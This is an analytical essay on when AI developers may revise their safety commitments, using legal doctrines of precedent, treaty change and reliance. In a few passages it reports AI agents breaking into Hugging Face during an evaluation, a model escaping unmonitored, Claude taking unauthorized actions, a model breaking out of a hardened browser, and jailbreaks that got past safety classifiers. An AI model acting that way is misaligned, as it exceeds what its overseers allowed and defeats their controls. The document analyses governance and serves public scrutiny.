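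The justices also admitted that some of the facts behind *Roe* had changed. In 1973 a fetus could usually survive outside the womb from about 28 weeks, and by 1992 this sometimes happened at 23 or 24 weeks. But they held that this affected only when states could start banning most abortions, because *Roe* tied that power to the fetus's ability to survive and not to a particular week. A new fact undermines only the part of a rule that relied on the old one. By the same logic, Anthropic's doubts about its sixfold safety margin were a reason to change the margin, but not to change what the company would do once a model crossed the threshold.

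In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled a tax precedent mainly because of the internet. Under a rule from 1967, which the Court had kept in 1992, a state could make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a warehouse or an employee. In 1992, fewer than 2 percent of Americans had internet access, and states were losing an estimated $694 million to $3 billion in tax each year. By 2018, about 89 percent had access, and the estimated annual loss was $8 billion to $33 billion. The majority thought the rule was already wrong in 1992 and that the internet had made the error far more harmful.

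Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by three colleagues. He agreed that the 1967 decision was wrong and that online shopping had transformed the economy, but he saw that transformation as the reason to leave the rule alone. An important industry had grown up under the rule, and he thought any change that might disrupt that industry should come from Congress. So judges can agree about how the facts have changed and still disagree about what to do. The party asking for a new rule also has to explain why the change makes the old rule work badly.

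### The stricter test in treaty law

A safety commitment is like a treaty, and unlike a precedent, in that the party that wants to escape it is the one that made it. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their agreement, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state also cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking its obligations. According to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note on how states may leave an energy treaty, states can use the rule only in exceptional circumstances.

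The International Court of Justice refused to apply the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and gave notice in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, citing profound political changes, the project's worsening economics, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The court held that the political and economic conditions of 1977 had not been an essential basis of the agreement, and that the environmental developments had not been completely unforeseen. The treaty also had provisions that Hungary could have used to adapt the project.

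Hungary's reasons are uncomfortably similar to the ones AI companies give. But Article 62 would be too strict for these companies if applied literally. People who write safety frameworks spend much of their time imagining how AI might develop, so almost nothing that happens will be completely unforeseen. A fairer test is whether a company could have foreseen roughly how large the change would be and made the promise anyway.

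### Sorting the changes

For AI commitments, it helps to sort the claimed changes into five kinds and to ask about foreseeability separately for each.

| What has changed | When it supports loosening a promise | Could a company have foreseen it in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the danger | Good tests indicate that the danger is smaller than it seemed | It could foresee growing abilities, but not whether a feared danger would prove real |
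| Evidence about the safeguard | The safeguard doesn't work, or a cheaper one works as well | Often not in any detail |
| Rivals' conduct | Rivals behave worse than the company assumed | Yes, in general terms |
| Politics | The promise openly depended on government action | Yes |
| Cost of compliance alone | Only if the cost is of a different order from the one the company accepted | Yes |

The first row is easy to misapply. In an if-then commitment, the arrival of a dangerous ability triggers the promised response, so it can never be a reason to abandon that response, just as an insurer can't cancel a fire policy because the house is on fire. Only evidence that the ability is less dangerous than people thought can support loosening the commitment.

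The people who designed responsible scaling policies foresaw reckless rivals in 2023 and attached a condition to using them as an excuse. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to develop the idea of such policies. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes METR's introductory post, which covered the possibility that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. METR suggested that a company might then continue if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too dire.

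Treaty law's rule about a party's own conduct also partly applies here. Amodei says that leading the field helps Anthropic pull other companies towards safer practices, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Accelerating the field doesn't breach any promise, so it would not count against the company under Article 62. But it does make the speed of the race a weaker excuse for a company at the front than for one at the back.

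Cost deserves the least weight because a commitment is largely an agreement to accept a cost. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a pause turns out to cost about what the company expected, nothing relevant has changed.

### Anthropic's reasons in February 2026

Two of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 are claims about changed facts: its tests had been inconclusive, and politics had turned against regulation.

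Slow government action is the weaker of the two. Anthropic says that it recognised from the start that it probably could not manage some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would have seen the danger by the time it needed them. If Anthropic was hoping for this, it knew that it might not happen. Karnofsky also calls the outlook for regulation "not a very recent update", and says that he had been pushing for the new policy for about a year. During that year, Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2 with the pause commitment still in place.

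The political climate can also reverse quickly. In February, Anthropic wrote that discussions of safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord on superintelligence that recommended placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither is a law that limits dangerous models. But if a company loosens a promise because of the political climate, it should be ready to restore it when the climate improves.

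By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk. But passing these tests did not establish that the risk was high, because knowing the answers to questions about virology is different from being able to grow a virus. Anthropic therefore supported a "wet-lab" trial, in which people do real laboratory work, and called the results ambiguous. It added that more powerful models are out before such studies finish.

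Anthropic did not name the trial, and Karnofsky described its results as still to come. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published six days before version 3.0, may or may not report the same trial, but its results fit Anthropic's description well. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The participants tried five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged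 the results.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better in four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

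*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The two results are compatible, since written advice may help much more with written questions than with keeping cells alive, and participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But neither result clearly shows what an attacker with a year to work could do with a newer model.

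Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that the danger was harder to measure than it had expected, but not that the danger was smaller than it had feared. This is a good reason to redesign the tests but a poorer reason to narrow the pause commitment, because the old policy already required staff to treat an unclear result as a crossed threshold, as Anthropic did when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards.

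Anthropic's better argument is about persuasion. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and other companies to act. An unclear result can justify caution inside one company, but it is unlikely to persuade a legislature to act. The company learned this by running the policy, and it weakens the case for a long pause as a way to raise the alarm. We can only guess how far this applies to the later thresholds, because the evidence comes from the threshold for helping novices and the narrowed promise was about much more capable models.

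### Who has to prove what

With evidence like this, the answer depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If a company must show that its model gives novices little help before it may relax a safeguard, the trial by Hong and colleagues is not enough, because its results are consistent with a 2.6-fold improvement. If critics must show that the model gives substantial help before the company has to do anything, the trial is not enough for them either, because its results are also consistent with no help at all.

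Karnofsky describes a potentially vast gap between being unable to argue well that risks are low and being able to convince people that they are high. He expects AI companies to be in this gap for a long time, and thinks a company that stopped unilaterally during that time would probably look as if it were crying wolf. He also objects to any strong presumption against revising a policy, and wants people to judge each change on its merits. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he writes, but not hard to change every policy for any reason.

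This is sensible advice for someone who can see all the evidence, but most people outside Anthropic can't. The company has the test results and the unfiltered models, and it can pay for a trial. If critics had to prove the danger, the company could win the argument by commissioning only small studies, or none, so the burden of proof should be on the company when it wants to loosen a promise. Courts do much the same when they ask for a special justification, and treaty law doesn't let a state be the only judge of its own excuse. Under the Vienna Convention (FCDO, 1980), a state that wants to leave a treaty must notify the other parties in writing, and if one of them objects, they have to seek a settlement.

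No company could ever prove complete safety, though, because each study would be out of date before it ended, so the burden can't be set that high. How much proof to ask for should depend on what the safeguard costs. Anthropic says it could apply the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, so it makes sense to keep them until there is good evidence that they are unnecessary. A pause of several years would cost vastly more, and a company could reasonably want stronger evidence of danger before starting one. That difference in cost would explain why Anthropic kept the safeguards but narrowed its commitment to pause. If that is the reason, Anthropic should say so plainly, because the evidence was equally ambiguous in both cases.

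A company can also make its evidence less ambiguous. Before a trial begins, it could publish which result would lead it to relax a safeguard and which would lead it to add one, then recruit enough participants to tell the two apart. Hong and colleagues similarly registered their design and main measure in advance.

### When the evidence gets worse

OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty about cyberattacks in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general instruction (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached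 this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI kept its commitment here. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI also took a cautious approach to the burden of proof. It slowed the release before it knew whether Astra had reached the threshold, because it could not show that the model was below it.

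OpenAI also took measures that went further. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra wasn't involved. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also begun to monitor all reinforcement learning that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the training it covered.

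Part of what changed here was the evidence about the safeguard. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody had been monitoring the escaped model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and would revise the document. Readers can learn little from such an announcement about whether the new text will be stricter throughout, since a company can add monitoring in one place and relax a threshold in another.

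On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

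This helps explain why the uncertainty about Astra lasted less than a month, while the uncertainty about biology had lasted more than nine months. A company can prove that a cyberattack works by running it safely against its own copy of a browser. But nobody can ethically demonstrate that a novice can make a biological weapon, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes and argue about what the results mean. A rule about burdens of proof therefore matters most for the dangers that are hardest to demonstrate.

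OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. Anthropic had also slowed down that summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

Anthropic's next delay came without a preceding incident, after the company decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could offer at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading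 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects less from the delay. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model suggests that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even several times that figure would be small.

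### Whether tightening should be easier than loosening

People seem to accept that a company may tighten its rules on a suspicion, though they would want much more before it loosened them. Amodei pointed to no new incident or discovery when Anthropic delayed in November, and almost nobody would object on that ground. The delay would be hard to defend if every revision required changed facts.

Adding a safeguard should take less evidence than removing one, partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, which otherwise has a chance *p* of happening. The safeguard is worth having if *p* × $1 billion is more than $10 million, so *p* must be above 1 percent. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the possible harm is much larger than the cost. A company should add the safeguard as soon as it thinks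 *p* is above 1 percent, and should remove it only when it has good grounds to think *p* is below 1 percent. The threshold is the same for both decisions, but it takes far less evidence to show that a danger might be real than to show that it almost certainly isn't.

A developer that wants to release a model is also likely to underestimate *p*, so outsiders should trust its reassurances less than its warnings. They shouldn't do this automatically, because a pause can be good publicity and, if Lifland is right, some pauses slow progress less than they appear to.

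There are serious arguments against making rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen. Such rules will tend to get stricter over time, whatever the evidence. Companies will notice this and promise less in the first place. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had thought people would treat loosening as dishonourable. An employee who suspects that a precaution will become permanent may also argue against trying it.

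Stricter rules can also make things less safe. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's effort to protect its model weights may have drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements to its general security. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at first, including work by people who defend computer systems. A company that adds rules on a hunch can end up with many rules and no idea which ones are helping.

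Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company that slows down at its own discretion can speed up again the same way, and outsiders won't know whether the reason for slowing down still applies.

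On balance the lower bar for tightening is right, because waiting for proof would have meant leaving Astra under the old security rules for most of August. But a company that tightens a rule should still say which evidence worried it and what would have to be true for the measure to end. OpenAI's hold on its largest run roughly fits this description, since it lasted until the new security requirements were in place. Ending a temporary measure on terms the company published at the start isn't a loosening and shouldn't need special justification. If the company published no such terms, it should have to meet the same burden of proof as for weakening any other promise.

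## Checking whether the commitment can be carried out

A company may also argue that it can't do what it promised, whether or not anything has changed. When courts consider similar arguments about a precedent, they ask whether it is workable, meaning that people can understand the rule and apply it consistently. The term is easy to misuse, because anyone who finds a rule burdensome is tempted to call it unworkable.

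### Two rules that judges could not apply

In *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not impose the federal minimum wage and overtime rules on states "in areas of traditional governmental functions". The Court gave examples of these functions but didn't explain how to recognise one. Four months later, the public transit system in San Antonio, Texas, told its employees that it no longer had to follow the overtime rules. An employee named Garcia and several colleagues eventually sued for overtime pay.

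When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), lower courts had already held that licensing drivers and running a highway authority were protected functions, but that regulating traffic and running a mental health facility were not. The majority looked for a better test and found none. A historical test would force judges to decide arbitrarily how old a function had to be. A test based on services that only a government would provide might protect almost nothing, since a state can usually pay a private firm to do the work. The Court had also spent decades trying to draw a similar distinction in tax law, holding in 1911 that supplying water was not an essential function of government and in 1937 that it was. The Court overruled the 1976 decision as "unsound in principle and unworkable in practice".

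Both decisions were five to four, as Louk notes in the Yale Law Journal. Justice Harry Blackmun was in the majority both times. He voted for the rule in 1976, and nine years later, after seeing how courts had applied it, he wrote the opinion that overturned it.

Chief Justice Roberts made a similar complaint about the *Chevron* doctrine in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The doctrine required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Roberts wrote that nobody had ever defined ambiguity, so one judge might see it everywhere and another might never find it. He thought the exceptions the Court kept adding had made the doctrine even harder to apply.

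Justice Kagan replied in dissent that judges deal with ambiguity all the time. For example, if a contract is still ambiguous after they have tried everything else, they interpret it against the party that drafted it. She cited a study that found judges agreed with each other more when they used *Chevron*. Roberts answered that they agreed because agencies tend to win once a judge has found ambiguity, and that their agreement didn't show whether ambiguity is easy to identify. Kagan also asked, "difficult as compared to what?", because judges would now have to give agencies' views "respect" and she expected them to argue about what that required. Her question matters for AI commitments because a company that drops an unworkable promise usually replaces it with another, which may be no easier to apply.

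A safety commitment isn't unworkable just because it costs a lot, and expense was not the problem in either case. For San Antonio, the overtime law was costly but clear. The exemption would have saved money, but nobody could say who qualified for it, and the Court abolished it and left the transit authority to pay. Four questions help to distinguish an unworkable commitment from an expensive one. Can anyone tell whether a model has crossed the threshold? Does the safeguard exist, or could the company build it in time? Does the rule reward people for avoiding evidence? Would fixing the commitment be better than dropping it?

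### Can anyone tell whether a model has crossed the threshold?

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its pre-set capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave its biology tests as the main example. But the old RSP required staff to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if they were unsure. This resembles the contract rule that Kagan described, which resolves ambiguity against the party that wrote the text. A company can work with an ambiguous threshold if it has a rule like this for deciding unclear cases.

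The ASL-3 security standard was harder to apply. Karnofsky reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people thought it required Anthropic to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others thought it didn't cover such employees. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met the standard on the narrower reading even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The people who had to carry out the standard disagreed about what it required, as judges did about the rule they had to apply before *Garcia*. Anthropic settled the disagreement in May 2025 by choosing the narrower reading.

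Outsiders are in a worse position because they have only the published text. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept commitments this vague, but allowed that some discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

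Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer in 2025. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model crossed the first threshold for automating AI research if it could speed up AI development, or had already done so, to the point where progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, DeepMind replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates". In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers announce such changes, Zhu (2026) notes that DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened". The old and new texts, which Zhu prints together, also differ in that a model now crosses the threshold only if somebody has actually used it to speed up research.

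In DeepMind's defence, the "e.g." meant that it had never promised to treat a doubling as the threshold, and a doubling of AI progress is hard to measure. Anthropic had to clarify what it meant by a similar phrase in version 3.1 of its RSP, and it added a worked example in version 3.4. But removing the number mostly hides the difficulty. DeepMind's staff still have to estimate how fast AI is progressing, and now they also have to decide what "substantially" means and which years to compare with. An outsider who thought that progress had doubled could once have pointed to the text, but can now only argue about the meaning of that word. The Supreme Court had a similar problem in its tax cases, where it tried "essential", "usual" and "traditional" functions without getting any closer to a test.

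A precise number can still make a bad rule. Until June 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a rule that it could release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The rule was easy to check, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed. xAI then replaced the figure with a general reference to criteria for acceptable risk. A stricter figure would have been just as easy to check and would not have been so lenient.

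### Does the safeguard exist?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a safeguard may be out of reach. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed the ways an attacker might steal a model's weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, and defined five levels of security. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 3 is aimed at criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3.

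This evidence is less decisive for the old RSP than it looks, because Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and so had not promised level 5. It now recommends that the industry meet roughly level 4 against theft by states. Karnofsky's claim is narrower. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar.

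But the old policy required a pause in that situation. A company can always keep a promise to build a safeguard or stop, because it can always stop. So the old commitment was workable in the courts' sense, though extremely burdensome. Anthropic's real objection is to that burden and to what its rivals would do during a pause. The objection is serious, but RAND's finding isn't evidence for either part of it.

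RAND was also describing 2024 when it wrote "currently". In May 2026, researchers published the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which begins to set out what level 5 would require of a data centre. An essay by the team behind the RAND report, published by the think tank IFP, proposes a national sprint to reach that level. The standard and the essay suggest that a company that can't reach level 5 alone might do so by working with a government, though neither shows that anyone has built such a system.

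If Anthropic had promised only existing safeguards, it would have had to leave out some of its most successful ones. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, its researchers developed "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says they prioritized this work largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

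Much of the remaining work was organisational. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply inside Anthropic's products and keep updating both. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decided which customers to exempt. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to use the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made Claude this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the RSP. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and that some other companies have introduced similar filters. A demanding rule can therefore lead a company to develop the means of meeting it.

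How much protection the filters give is less clear. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic estimated that a determined person could get past any model's safeguards in about ten hours. Another commenter, whose team had run the test behind this claim, replied that it had involved chemical weapons, which Anthropic had left out of the filters' scope at the time. The team later got past the biological filters as well, and the weakness was then fixed. That took about 40 hours, which is not long for a group prepared to spend a year on a weapon. Karnofsky calls the safeguards a partial success and is unsure whether they were worth the effort.

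The same critic argues that Anthropic should never have made the promise about state-backed thieves. Almost no large computing project has ever been secure against a determined state, and the critic says Anthropic employees dismissed this warning. The critic also thinks the promise did harm, because some people in AI safety made plans that assumed China could not steal the most advanced models.

The usual reply, that nobody could know what was achievable before trying, is a good defence of ASL-3 but a poor one of the higher levels, at least after 2024. Karnofsky says he expected companies to push back on anything infeasible, and thought some goals might prove easier than they looked. The classifiers support him. But he concedes that even then he thought security against states was unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon. RAND's report also thanks Karnofsky and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's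 head of security, so people close to the RSP had good reason to know of its "not possible" verdict by mid-2024. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy before it dropped the general promise to pause.

A company can honestly promise to stop unless it builds a certain safeguard, even if it may never manage to build it, as long as it is willing to stop. Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped develop the idea of such policies. If Anthropic's leaders felt the same way, the problem with the promise was their lack of willingness to stop, not the difficulty of the safeguard.

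### Does the rule reward looking away?

Under the old RSP, Anthropic would have faced a long pause or slowdown if it had found that a model crossed CBRN-4, the higher weapons threshold, or AI R&D-5, the higher threshold for automating AI research. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked these abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His account supports a change he led, so it is not neutral evidence, but people don't often volunteer that their own company assessed risks under this kind of pressure.

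The pressure depends on how much a company loses by declaring a threshold crossed and how much room the tests leave for argument. Treating unclear results cautiously was workable at ASL-3 because Anthropic's safeguards were nearly ready. At the higher thresholds, the same tie-breaker could have stopped the company for years because of a doubtful test, which would have made it very tempting to fudge the result.

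However, any rule with serious consequences gives people a reason to misreport. Athletes have reason to hide doping, so sports organisations have someone else take the samples. Under the old RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Most developers have even fewer checks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers a score of zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

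Karnofsky wants outside review but describes it as experimental. The reviewers would see highly sensitive material, and Anthropic could hardly dispute their conclusions publicly without revealing it. Many of the obvious candidates are nonprofits that might hope for donations from Anthropic's employees. These are reasons to take time choosing reviewers, but they don't justify permanently leaving the decision to the people who have the most to lose from it.

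Version 3.0 reduces the pressure in a different way. Anthropic describes the level of risk in a Risk Report and usually faces no automatic penalty if that level is high. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, and he is probably right. The drawback is that Anthropic could honestly report a high risk and then carry on.

### Would a repair serve better than repeal?

In *Garcia*, the majority considered the alternative tests before abandoning the rule, and in *Loper Bright*, Roberts pointed to decades of failed attempts to fix *Chevron*. But in 2019 the Supreme Court had kept a closely related doctrine, on agencies' interpretations of their own regulations, and spelled out its limits. Kagan thought the case for keeping *Chevron* was at least as strong. A company that wants to repeal a commitment should likewise list the fixes it considered and explain why each would fail.

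Anthropic did this for one repair, when it explained why it would not define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance became easy. Karnofsky discusses another repair, keeping the old policy in force until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He says this would not obviously have been wrong. But staff would have had two conflicting plans, one built around achievable targets and the other around whatever would make the risk very low. He also feared that if Anthropic invoked the clause and nobody reacted, other developers would conclude that they could drop such promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

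He argues that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record. This is good advice for deciding what staff should work on, but much less convincing for deciding when to stop, because how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on which safeguards its developer finds achievable.

A more modest repair would have kept the pause but limited its length. The old commitment had no time limit, and Karnofsky's main worry was a pause that might last for years. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, which showed that it could manage a shorter delay.

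Kagan's question about what the alternative would be raises a problem for version 3.0. Anthropic now promises to delay in two cases, and both depend on its competitors, so its staff have to assess other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards. Karnofsky himself says it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, even what their models can do. Under the old policy, Anthropic could at least test its own models, so the old trigger for a pause would be better if workability were the only concern.

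## Weighing who relied on the commitment

Even when a company has a good reason to change a promise, the change can hurt people who planned around it. Lawyers call what these people stand to lose a reliance interest. Judges agree that reliance interests matter but disagree about what counts as one. This disagreement is a problem for AI commitments, because hardly anyone signs a contract relying on a company's safety policy. People are more likely to rely on one when they take a job or decide not to campaign against the company.

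### What courts count as reliance

In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Supreme Court overruled two recent decisions that had barred juries considering a death sentence from hearing evidence about the murder's effect on the victim's family. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the case for following precedent is strongest in disputes about property and contracts, where people have relied on the rule, and that the opposite is true of rules about procedure and evidence. Home buyers rely on the law of ownership when they decide what to pay, but almost nobody makes plans based on what evidence a jury may hear.

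A year later, the justices who wrote the controlling opinion in *Casey* took a broader view. They wrote that for two decades people had organised their relationships and made choices about their lives knowing that abortion was available if contraception failed. They rejected the objection that nobody could have relied much on *Roe*, since people usually seek abortions after unplanned pregnancies and could quickly adjust if the law changed. In *Dobbs*, Justice Alito accepted that objection. He wrote that courts can evaluate the concrete reliance found in property and contract cases, but are poorly placed to judge how a right has affected society and the lives of women. The dissenters thought that decisions about where to live, what to study and which career to follow were concrete enough.

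For AI commitments, it makes sense to combine *Casey*'s wide view of what people can lose with Alito's demand for evidence. Someone who turned down another job in 2024 because of Anthropic's pause commitment has lost something real and can give details that others can check. A claim that the commitment changed the whole culture of AI safety may also be true but is very hard to test.

It also matters when people relied on the commitment. In *Janus*, public-sector unions said they had negotiated contracts assuming they could keep charging fees to non-members. Alito replied that those contracts would expire within a few years, and that the Court had openly doubted the precedent since 2012, so any union that signed after that knew the risk. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that more than 20 states had based laws on the precedent, and that those laws supported thousands of contracts covering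 millions of employees.

Contract law is a closer comparison because it deals with promises rather than precedents. Normally an American court will enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return. The exception is promissory estoppel, set out in section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. A promise can be binding even if the other side gave nothing in return, provided that the person making it should reasonably have expected others to act or hold back because of it, that they did so, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires".

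*Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959) is a standard example. The board of a Missouri company promised Anna Feinberg, who had worked there for 37 years, $200 a month for life from whenever she chose to retire. She retired about a year and a half later. New managers later decided the payments were a gift and halved them. The court made the company pay in full because she had given up a well-paid job in reliance on the promise and by then could not realistically find another.

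### Who may have relied on Anthropic's policy

Most of the public evidence about reliance on the RSP comes from an argument that followed version 3.0. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, collected much of it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who accused Anthropic and its staff of presenting the commitments as firmer than they were and of using them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that Anthropic had also used them to attract investors, but said he couldn't confirm this.

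| Who | What they may have given up | Can they get it back? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who joined | Other jobs | They can leave, but they can't recover the years | Fair: an Anthropic employee concedes that the policy helped recruitment, but few people have described their own case |
| Investors | The chance to invest elsewhere or to demand conditions | The money, yes; their influence over the company, probably not | Poor |
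| Customers | The chance to choose another supplier | Mostly, by switching | Poor |
| Critics who held back | Time in which they could have campaigned | No | Good on what staff told them, weaker on what they did as a result |
| Other developers | The cost of writing similar policies | Mostly, since they can revise their own | Good that they followed Anthropic, poor that they counted on it to pause |
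| Legislators who chose lighter rules | A period of unusual public interest in regulation | Partly, by legislating later | Poor on whether the policy changed any decision |

There is some evidence that employees relied on the commitment. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that many people had relied on the pause commitment and made career decisions because of it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed in a reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh, reproduced by Mowshowitz, that the RSP "definitely played some role" in recruitment. But not every employee has a claim. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, points out that the senior staff who drafted the policy can hardly say it deceived them. He adds that they are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. The employees with the best claim joined later, had no part in writing the policy,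 and had good alternatives to working at Anthropic.

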